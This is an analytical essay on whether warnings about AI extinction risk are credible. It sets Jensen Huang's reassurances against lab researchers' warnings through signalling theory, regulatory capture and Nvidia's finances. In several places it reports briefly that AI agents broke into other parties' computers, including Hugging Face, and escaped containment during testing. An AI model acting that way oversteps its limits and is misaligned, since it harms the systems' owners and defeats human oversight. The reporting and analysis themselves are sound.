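A single resignation from such a lab would be almost worthless as evidence, however much the person gave up. A wave of resignations would be better evidence, especially if it included the people who know most. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". An anonymous survey confirming that would be more informative than any one resignation.

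A sacrifice also shows only that the person giving a warning believes it. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that the world would end on 21 May. His warning was expensive, but he based it on a radio preacher's reading of the Bible. Lab researchers work with models that the public hasn't seen, and this difference in what they know matters more than what any of them gave up.

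### What people gave up by leaving

Five well-known people have left AI companies amid concerns about safety since 2023, and their departures cost them very different amounts:

| Who left | What was at stake | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton (Google, May 2023) | A job he had held for ten years, at the age of 75 | He could speak freely about the risks |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI, April 2024) | Shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth | OpenAI let him keep them |
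| Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI, May 2024) | His post as chief scientist | He co-founded an AI company that raised $1 billion by September |
| Jan Leike (OpenAI, May 2024) | His job leading safety research | He joined Anthropic the same month |
| Jacob Coxon (Anthropic, September 2026) | Shares that would have begun to vest in two months | Fame, and attacks on his character |

Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, probably took the biggest financial risk. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and he refused although he expected to lose his shares. OpenAI dropped the threat to take them only after journalists reported on it. He kept the shares in the end, but this doesn't weaken the signal because he didn't know he would when he refused.

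The cases of Sutskever and Leike show that a famous researcher can leave a lab without sacrificing much. Hinton's departure also cost him little money, but he was telling the world that his life's work might be a disaster, which few people would enjoy doing.

Coxon argued that his departure should answer the charge of self-interest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said in an interview reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). Mills contrasts him with researchers who left Google over safety after years there, presumably with their shares already vested. But Coxon still has his OpenAI shares, so he gains if frightening people really does raise the value of AI companies.

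The value of what Coxon gave up is not public. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a researcher who left OpenAI after eight months with $700,000 of equity. At that rate, the six months Coxon needed would earn about $525,000. This is a very rough guide, since the companies differ and that researcher considers OpenAI overvalued. Coxon may well have lost more. Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion around the time he joined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, and Nolan reported in September that it might go public at close to $2 trillion.

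Someone who expects the world to end by 2030 has less use for shares, so giving them up would have cost an unbeliever more. That difference makes it a good signal in Spence's sense, though one could object that the sacrifice was smaller than it looks.

Coxon lost more than money. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, reports that people spread false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks extinction by 2030 is an absurd fantasy, but he valued Coxon's post for what it revealed about opinion inside the labs. That seems the right way to use it, since Coxon's most quoted sentence was about what the people building AI "earnestly believe", and his sacrifice is decent evidence that at least one of them is sincere.

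### Warnings from people who stayed

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs after backing Coxon. So did Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) describes Hubinger's post as "officially sanctioned, even approved". If that is right, Hubinger lost very little by posting it.

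Hubinger's statements are harder to explain as company publicity. He said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, whereas a publicist would want him to say that AI is dangerous but that Anthropic has the danger under control. The company responded to Coxon by pointing to its safety tests and its policy on when to slow down, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic would have had no need to reassure the public if it wanted people to be frightened. However, Hubinger also stressed that the risk from current models is low, which suits Anthropic because it sells those models.

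Chief executives are easier to criticize because they warn about AI while building it. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* notes that in May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three went on building more capable models. Nolan reports that on 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. That was about two weeks before Altman supported a slower pace.

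Marks explained that companies keep building despite their warnings because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. If an executive under those pressures would build whether or not he believed the warnings, then we can't infer from his building whether he believes them. For the same reason, his warnings are weak evidence that he believes them.

Acts that lose a company money are more informative. Tom's Hardware reports that earlier in 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk when it refused. So Anthropic will give up some business for its principles, but that dispute was about military use of its models and had little to do with extinction. According to Nolan, Anthropic and OpenAI also took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents,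 which bears more directly on the warnings.

### Is fear good advertising?

Huang's critics usually treat a warning as something that costs its speaker money, or at worst nothing. Another group of people, many of whom dislike Nvidia as much as they dislike Anthropic, think that warnings bring money in. Their argument is roughly:

1. A technology that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful.
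2. Investors and customers pay more for powerful technology.
3. So when AI companies frighten people, they advertise their products.

The charge dates back at least to the 2023 chatbot boom, when Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* put it as "The paranoia is the marketing." Seymour uses the term "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings fit a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue agents generate press and impress investors. Jones adds that other companies would pay a lot for a tenth of the coverage.

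Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails (Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). He thinks the warnings can sell the product, "intentional or not", even if the risks are real. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Both writers are therefore making a claim about what warnings do for the industry, while Huang goes further and accuses the people who give them of ulterior motives.

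The evidence that warning about AI helps a company's business is weak. Anthropic's reported valuation roughly doubled between May and September while its staff were talking about extinction, so the warnings evidently didn't ruin the company. But they may have mattered much less than its revenue, which was also growing very fast. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead over its rivals largely to an early focus on business customers. Nvidia has also done extremely well, even though its chief executive tells people not to worry about AI.

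Serazio's own research suggests that AI companies appeal to customers with benefits rather than fear. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. He could reply that the companies aim fear at investors, and that it spreads through the news for free. This may be right, but the companies also seem to see fear as a problem. Anthropic's prospectus was expected to list the public's hostility to AI as a key risk to the business, according to a CNBC report described by Gizmodo.

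The argument also fails to distinguish power, which helps sell a product, from uncontrollability, which is a defect. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were mostly warning that nobody knows how to make very capable AI do what it is told, and that would presumably put off a bank choosing software for its payments system.

If the critics are right that a company's warning benefits the company whether or not it is true, the warning is worse than cheap talk, and listeners should learn almost nothing from it. That would be a good reason to discount what Altman and Amodei say, but not what Hinton says, since he has no model to sell.

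### Subpoenas and a prospectus

The companies have also drawn unwelcome attention from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

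On 26 October, the FTC demanded that Anthropic's executives testify, the same day the company pitched its shares to investors. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

Not all of this is a consequence of speaking out. The FTC acted after the companies' agents had broken into other people's computers, and it would probably have done so even if nobody at either company had ever mentioned extinction. Anthropic did tell investors that its position on safety could provoke "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*), and Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to bear this out. But OpenAI received the same kind of demand for documents,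 and people at other AI companies have also received demands to testify.

The warnings could still become expensive for the companies, because the FTC can act against businesses that mislead their customers. If a company advertises strong safeguards while the head of its alignment team says it has no plan for the systems it is trying to build, the company may have to reconcile the two claims in a legal defense.

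The day after Coxon resigned, the investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk of extinction "better appear on their S-1", the document that a company files before selling shares to the American public (SiliconANGLE). Anthropic did tell investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks runs to 69,800 words, about four and a half times as long as Meta's was, according to a count in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

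Azhar called this the best test of whether Anthropic seriously believes the warnings, but it was fairly easy to pass. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out an important risk but have little ground to sue if it lists too many, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. After Hubinger's post, any sensible lawyer would have included extinction whatever the executives believed, so including it is much weaker evidence of their beliefs than leaving it out would have been.

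### What it would cost Huang to be wrong

Reassurance can be cheap too. If Huang is wrong about 2030 and everyone dies, he is no worse off for having made the prediction, because no one is left to criticize him. If he is right, he can remind people of it for the rest of his career. Someone who confidently predicts the end of the world will never get credit for being right. In this narrow sense, "0%" is a cheaper claim than "we will all be dead by 2030". Hubinger's "more than 10%" is cheap in the same way as Huang's zero, since neither outcome would ruin his reputation.

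Huang would lose a lot in a smaller disaster, since a Fortune headline put his wealth at $172 billion in July. VnExpress reports that when an interviewer asked why the public should trust him, given Nvidia's interests, he answered that Nvidia's success depends on the industry releasing safe products and that its value would fall otherwise. That exposure gives him a real reason to want AI to be safe, but it is weak evidence for his estimate, because his shares would fall about as much after a disaster whether he had predicted 0% or 10%.

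Huang's spending doesn't settle the matter either. Nvidia pledged nearly $10 billion of investment in European technology during the tour that ended in Berlin, according to The Express Tribune. A company that expected the world to end next year would presumably keep its money, but one that saw a 10% chance of extinction could still invest. If an investment returns $130 for every $100 if humanity survives, and nothing if it doesn't, the expected return is $117. Someone who agreed with Hinton could make the same investment, just as Amodei can keep building models.

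People who disagree about whether the world will end can bet on it if the one who expects doom gets the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Huang could offer Coxon a similar bet. If he puts the chance of doom at zero, he would see any interest above the normal rate as extra profit at no added risk.

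However, a bet like this works best when the two sides' probability estimates are far apart. Hubinger's minimum of 10% over a decade implies only about 4% by the end of 2030. A fair repayment on $100 would then be about $104, plus ordinary interest, so the bet would hardly be worth arranging.

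## Who gains from warning, and who gains from reassurance?

Huang told CBS that the doomsday warnings made no sense to him, given who was making them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He then said he didn't know what their motives were. Hong quotes both remarks, which together make a weak argument. Huang inferred an ulterior motive because he had decided that nobody could sincerely believe the warnings, not because he had found one.

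That argument holds only if the chance of catastrophe is close to zero and everyone in the industry knows it. Otherwise the people giving warnings may simply be worried, as many researchers with nothing to sell are.

Huang has suggested specific motives on other occasions. In March 2026, months before any agent broke into Hugging Face, he said that scaring people makes "doomers" sound smarter, helps them raise money and sometimes helps them "secure regulatory capture" (Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026)). In July he told Axios that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage", without naming OpenAI or Anthropic. He also said on CBS that the labs want relief from existing laws.

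Huang's Goldman Sachs remark about creating demand by creating a problem implied another motive for the warnings, to sell cybersecurity. Nvidia launched its own security product about three weeks later. That does not justify concluding that Nvidia invented rogue agents, though Huang's reasoning would allow that conclusion.

### How rules can help the companies they restrict

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the usual outcome, because a few companies care intensely about rules that millions of customers barely notice. The standard example is the American board that regulated airlines from 1938, which for about four decades did not let any new company become a major national airline.

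A rule that applies equally to everyone can still favour large companies. Suppose a new law costs every AI developer $50 million a year in audits and paperwork. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in September, would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $100 million a year would spend half. If a few such start-ups closed and their customers moved to Anthropic, the law could easily leave Anthropic better off.

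People can support the same rule for different reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which pleased both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were closed. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI and called executives who want regulation the bootleggers. He may be right about some of them, but whether they profit from regulation has no bearing on whether the warnings about AI are correct.

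### What the labs have asked for

The best evidence for Huang's charge comes from OpenAI. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee for a federal agency that would license the most capable models, the kind of power that kept new airlines out. He also said the rules should not hold back small companies. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften parts of its AI Act that would have affected OpenAI's own products. OpenAI could have wanted a licensing law and thought the European one was badly written, but someone who suspects regulatory capture would also expect it to do both.

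In March 2025 OpenAI also suggested that the American government consider banning Chinese models in the United States and allied countries. A ban would have removed some of OpenAI's cheapest competitors from those markets. The week Huang spoke to Axios, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese companies over "distillation", which means training a model on the output of someone else's. Such sanctions could protect American labs' sales whether or not AI is dangerous.

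Anthropic has faced the charge more directly. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed to SB 53, a Californian law Anthropic had endorsed, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the law would be an unlikely choice for a company trying to crush start-ups.

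Huang had made a cruder version of the accusation in June 2025, when he said Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie that I've ever heard".

Amodei's essay on pacing also fits the usual account of capture poorly, because limits on the most capable models would restrain the leading labs and leave small companies alone. But leading companies can profit from a limit on themselves. In 1971 the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. Tobacco companies then spent less on advertising and their profits rose, since each had been advertising largely to keep up with the others. Suppose two labs each spend an extra $20 billion on computing power and finish with the same customers as before. Agreeing not to spend it would save them $40 billion in total. They would probably need the government's help to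 make such an agreement, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce.

I don't think this alone explains Amodei's essay. He committed to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Anthropic would lose its lead if a rival outside the agreement kept going.

Still, most of the money the labs saved would otherwise have gone to the companies that sell them computing power, and Nvidia is the largest of these.

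### What a slowdown could cost Nvidia

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, three days after Huang spoke in Berlin. That was about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it, or 93%, came from data centres. The company's profit was $65.3 billion, or more than $700 million a day.

Nvidia has also committed to pay its suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is about ten months of revenue. Nvidia would presumably still owe much of it if demand fell, so even a short slowdown could be expensive.

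Three direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its financial year, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*. Nvidia doesn't name them, and they may not be the final users, because Nvidia's *Segment Information* also counts distributors and server manufacturers as direct customers. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, and they rent some of the computing capacity they buy to AI labs. Outsiders therefore can't say how much Nvidia would lose if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down.

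Huang told Stratechery that a data centre using one gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and the building. That leaves roughly $40 billion for computing equipment. In 2025 Nvidia announced a partnership to supply at least ten gigawatts of systems to OpenAI. If OpenAI delayed one of those gigawatts, its suppliers would wait longer for about $40 billion, a third of what Nvidia now earns in a quarter.

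Amodei's proposal might cost Nvidia less than this suggests, though. Labs would take longer over each new model, but customers would keep using the existing ones, and both that use and safety testing require chips.

Public fear is probably the bigger threat to Nvidia's sales. In the March interview, Huang said that he most wished for faster construction of data centres and their power supplies, and that AI's falling popularity was among his greatest concerns. Frightened voters can stop a data centre without agreement among labs. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that tracks corporate influence, lists in its profile of Huang state bills that the trade association TechNet has opposed. They include restrictions on data centres in Colorado and New Jersey, and a Rhode Island bill that would let people sue AI companies for harm. TechNet speaks for many companies, so the list is only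 weak evidence of what Huang wants.

### Chips for China

Doomsday warnings also affect where Nvidia can sell. Few governments would want a rival to have the best equipment for building a technology that could end civilisation or decide a war, but if AI is more like the internet, an export ban looks like lost business. Amodei said in January 2026 that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

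Huang argues for selling AI chips to China on the grounds that Chinese researchers will publish good open models whatever America does. He told Stratechery that if they build those models on American technology, American companies will be ready to run the models when they spread abroad. He says that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market has fallen to zero and that export policy has "largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

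The export controls have certainly cost Huang money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025, when new rules left it with unsold H20 chips, which it had been selling to Chinese customers. It later obtained licences but sold only about $60 million of H20s under them. Its latest forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China. Nvidia may not be losing much for now. Huang said in March that nothing in the supply chain could double, and while chips are that scarce, a chip sold in China would mostly replace one sold elsewhere. The gain from looser controls would come mainly from sales to China in later years.

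Huang has lobbied at the top of government. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) describes a day of private meetings in December 2025. That month, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s New Best Bud Is Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang—for Now*, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's second-most-powerful AI chip to China. He also signed an order aimed at stopping states from regulating AI, days after Huang urged lawmakers to oppose state rules. The timing doesn't prove that Huang influenced these decisions, and Sacks wanted much the same things. But if regulatory capture means getting the policy that suits your company, Huang has been at least as successful as the labs.

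Huang's influence has limits. In July the Commerce Department said it was investigating possible violations of export rules on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Republican senator Kevin Cramer says Huang sees China mainly as a big customer and gives too little weight to national security. Huang resigned on 12 November after revelations about his private life, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November under pressure from Trump (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO* (2026)). He now owes a favour to a president who calls the danger from AI a hoax, though he made all the statements discussed here before his reinstatement.

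### Open models and Hugging Face

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on servers they control. Open models are good for Nvidia because people who download them usually run them on its chips (Fortune, 2026). They also give Nvidia more customers while its largest customers are designing their own chips.

Nvidia has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, more than anyone else, and in July Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter in favour of open models, according to SiliconANGLE.

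Safety rules are a particular problem for open models. A lab can withdraw a closed model or monitor its use, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If governments believed that a sufficiently capable model could kill everyone, they would probably restrict open releases first. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) notes that supporters of open models were much less keen on the September proposals than the heads of the closed labs.

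Nvidia now plans to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, of which about $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay. Regulators have not yet cleared the deal, and Nvidia hopes to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*. Huang has promised that developers will not have to use Nvidia's chips, DW reports. Even if he keeps that promise, Nvidia would learn which models and datasets are becoming popular, as Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out.

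When Huang told Klein in September that testers had failed to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face, he was already trying to buy Hugging Face. That gave him a reason to blame OpenAI rather than Hugging Face's security. But OpenAI also blamed its own missing safeguards in its report, so his interest makes no difference to whether he was right.

### Reasons for Huang to encourage the warnings

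Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if fear does raise the value of AI companies, Nvidia gains from the warnings Huang criticises. It invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in its 2026 financial year, mostly in AI model makers and start-ups, according to Game Industry Library (2026).

But these investments are small compared with the chip business. Suppose Nvidia owned 1% of Anthropic at a valuation of $2 trillion, and doomsday warnings raised that valuation by 10%. Nvidia would gain $2 billion, or about three days' profit.

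The belief behind the warnings, that AI will become extraordinarily capable, is worth much more to Nvidia, because it is why labs order hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment. Huang would benefit most if customers believed that AI will soon be immensely powerful and the public believed that it will be perfectly safe, which is quite close to what he says.

Nvidia can also make money from safety, by selling its security platform and the chips that would be needed for the tenfold growth in testing that Huang describes. An unscrupulous chip seller might have frightened people and sold them the remedy. Huang mostly reassures them instead, which is slight evidence that he is sincere.

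### How much to discount a speaker

A person's motive, like a bad track record, is a reason to trust their word less, but it doesn't weaken an argument that listeners can check. Huang's claim that labs should test more before release would be just as good coming from someone with nothing to gain. Even if Amodei secretly wanted a monopoly, the records of the Hugging Face break-in would be just as worrying.

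A motive can bias people's judgment without making them lie. In an experiment that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1995, pairs of people read the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both earned a bonus for correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,600 higher on average. When people read the file before learning their side, the gap was about $6,900. Like the people who knew their side before reading, Huang and Amodei already have a stake when they weigh new evidence about AI. Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

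People are more credible when what they say harms their own interests. American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that were so harmful to the speaker that no reasonable person would have made them without believing them.

Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and guesses how likely each speaker would be to say what they say in either case:

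| Speaker and statement | Chance of saying it if the danger is serious | Chance of saying it if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller reassures | 80% | 95% | 9% |
| Chip seller warns | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| Lab head warns | 70% | 40% | 16% |
| Academic with no stake warns | 60% | 15% | 31% |
| Academic with no stake reassures | 40% | 85% | 5% |

The chip seller's reassurance hardly changes anything, because he would probably have given it anyway. If he gave a warning, it would count for as much as the academic's. The percentages are made up, and people would argue most about the lab head's 40%. Huang would put it near 70%, which would make the warning worthless. Someone who thinks talk of extinction scares off customers would put it much lower.

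Huang is the chip seller in the first row, and his interests in data centres, exports and open models all give him reason to reassure people. His "0%" should therefore do very little to change listeners' minds. His statement that labs must close if they can't contain their experiments deserves more attention, because Nvidia would lose some of its most important customers if they closed. It would deserve still more if he said what evidence would convince him that labs should close.

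Amodei's claims are best considered separately. Export controls do Anthropic little harm and hurt its Chinese competitors, so listeners should discount his support for them about as heavily as they discount Huang's opposition. His view that no lab, including his own, can be trusted to slow down alone deserves less of a discount, because investors and customers would rather hear the opposite.

Hinton has no model or chip to sell, which makes him a better witness than people who sell either. Coxon is slightly less reliable than he looks, because he still owns shares in OpenAI. Academics have interests too. Some depend on grants from donors who worry about AI, and journalists are more likely to call a professor who predicts catastrophe than one who doesn't. Academics also haven't seen the labs' unreleased models, so the people with the least to gain often know less about what is coming.

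Huang's position also has support from people who don't sell chips. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. Narayanan and Kapoor do have a reputation as sceptics to protect, having written a book called *AI Snake Oil*. But their paper is still a better guide to whether Huang is right than his own remarks are.

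## Do the warnings themselves do harm?

Huang told Klein that predictions like Hinton's "are hurtful" and that alarmists are wrong to think they are doing a social good, as Scribner reports. According to Dina, he also said he would tell Hinton that it was irresponsible to say such things. Across his interviews he has named four harms:

- Young people don't go to college, because they expect AI to take the jobs it would lead to.
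- Workers and companies avoid useful AI tools.
- Towns turn against data centres.
- Governments base policy on "science fiction".

All four could be happening for reasons other than doomsday warnings. Huang also complains about forecasts of mass unemployment, often in the same remarks, and those forecasts would do a different kind of damage.

### Warnings about jobs and warnings about extinction

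In July Huang said that some AI leaders were frightening Americans with predictions of unemployment, although the large job cuts they feared had not happened. He named nobody, but The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026) points out that the remark fits Amodei, who has repeatedly said that AI could eliminate up to half of all white-collar jobs within one to five years. Amodei also wrote the most influential warning of September, so Huang understandably treats unemployment and death from AI as one subject. But people who expect to lose their jobs have reason to act quite differently from people who expect to die.

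| Harm | Could extinction warnings cause it? | Could job warnings cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Young people skip college | Only if they think the end is both near and likely | Yes, directly |
| Workers and companies avoid AI | Not easily, since one office's choice hardly changes the risk | Workers might, but companies would have a reason to buy it |
| Towns reject data centres | Yes, as a way to protest | Yes, for the same reason |
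| Policy follows "science fiction" | Yes | Hardly, since unemployment is a familiar problem |

The second row is awkward for Huang because the claim that AI can do half of a company's office work is a sales pitch to its managers, even if it sounds gloomy to the staff.

### Students

Huang explained the harm to students by saying that they fear for their job prospects, so by his account it comes from warnings about jobs. Many students do have that fear. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the students surveyed were concerned that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, and 57% felt daunted by the future.

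They don't seem to be giving up on college, though. The National Student Clearinghouse counted about 1% more students at American colleges in autumn 2025 than a year earlier. Fewer of them were studying computer science, which suggests that some students respond to job warnings by choosing another subject, though some may have been following Huang's 2024 advice about children and programming. The September 2026 warnings came too late to affect most of that autumn's new students, so any effect on enrolment would first show up in 2027.

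Even students who believe the extinction warnings have little reason to skip college. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2025 that a typical American degree returns about 12.5% a year on what it costs. Hubinger's minimum of 10% over a decade is a risk of roughly 1% a year, and a student who believed it should lower the expected return to a little over 11%, which is still an excellent investment. Skipping college would make financial sense only if a student believed something much stronger, such as that everyone will probably be dead by 2030.

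People may not do this calculation. The economist Joel Slemrod found in 1986 that Americans tended to save less in years when the Doomsday Clock, a magazine's symbolic measure of the danger of nuclear war, stood closer to midnight. This is only a correlation over a few decades, but it makes Huang's worry about young people's plans more plausible than the enrolment figures alone do.

### Workers and companies

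In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll of 1,330 Americans between 17 February and 20 March 2026, 41% of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried about losing work or hours to AI. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that more than half of respondents felt nervous about AI products and that excitement had declined over recent years. Their concerns were mainly about jobs, the economy, elections and relationships, not superintelligence, according to The Independent's *Anxiety about implications of AI is rapidly in the US* (2026).

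Worried people are using AI anyway. Gallup found that the share of American employees who used it at work at least a few times a year rose from 21% in 2023 to 45% in 2025. By the end of 2025, people were using AI for more of their work than most forecasters had expected. In June 2026 Huang urged everybody to "just go engage it", according to Fortune (2026), but a great many people evidently already had. These figures can't rule out that use would have grown even faster without the warnings. But Huang ranks this harm above the danger of catastrophe, and a harm that large should be easier to find.

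One experiment suggests that job warnings change fewer minds than Huang or the people who issue them suppose. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang told three groups of Americans that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told it was decades away, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". The experiment varied the date of the threat but not its severity, so it tested the effect of urgency more than the effect of fear. Those beliefs may also have become less stubborn as AI improved over the next two years.

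### Data centres

Huang's complaint is best supported on data centres, at least in the sense that opposition to them is real and hurts his industry. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

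Nvidia's head of sustainability, Josh Parker, blames "fear of the unknown" for opposition to data centers (Capelouto, 2026, *‘Fear of the unknown’ drives data center pushback, Nvidia exec says*). On 7 December, Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip maker Cerebras, suggested that people who hear that AI will kill all jobs and might destroy humanity direct their fear at data centers because AI itself is hard to point to, "but you can point at data centers" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Shouldn’t be allowed to talk in public’*).

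Feldman could be right about how the fear spreads, but opponents of data centers give other reasons. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution. These are known problems that don't depend on whether AI will kill anyone. But voters may be giving the reasons that sound most respectable, so this doesn't rule out Feldman's theory.

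The timing is better evidence. In the Annenberg poll, which ended months before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, 49% of Americans already opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a margin of error of between three and four points for the full sample. A later and better-known figure for opposition is 71%. If the later poll didn't offer a neutral answer, opinion may hardly have moved, because 70% of the people who took a side in the Annenberg poll were opposed.

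Feldman blames the builders for part of the trouble. He said even the fracking industry had been better at winning over small towns. When Cerebras was to be the tenant of a data centre in Texas, he rang the mayor, offered to call it off, and then asked the builder to give the high school a football field and pay its power bill for ten years. If such offers work, the towns' opposition probably had little to do with fear of extinction. He also said he knew of no data centre project running on time, and blamed late turbines and switches and a shortage of electricians.

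Whether a rejected data centre is a harm also depends on one's view of AI. Someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast would consider the rejection a benefit, or at least not a loss.

### Do doomsday warnings distract people?

Huang has also called fears about existential threats a "distraction", as Ruberry reports. He shares this complaint with some of the industry's harshest critics, who say that talk of extinction draws attention away from what AI is already doing to people. (They would like the public to worry more about bias and lost jobs, which is presumably not what Huang has in mind.)

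Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

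In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report that the doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest. Ratings for immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points.

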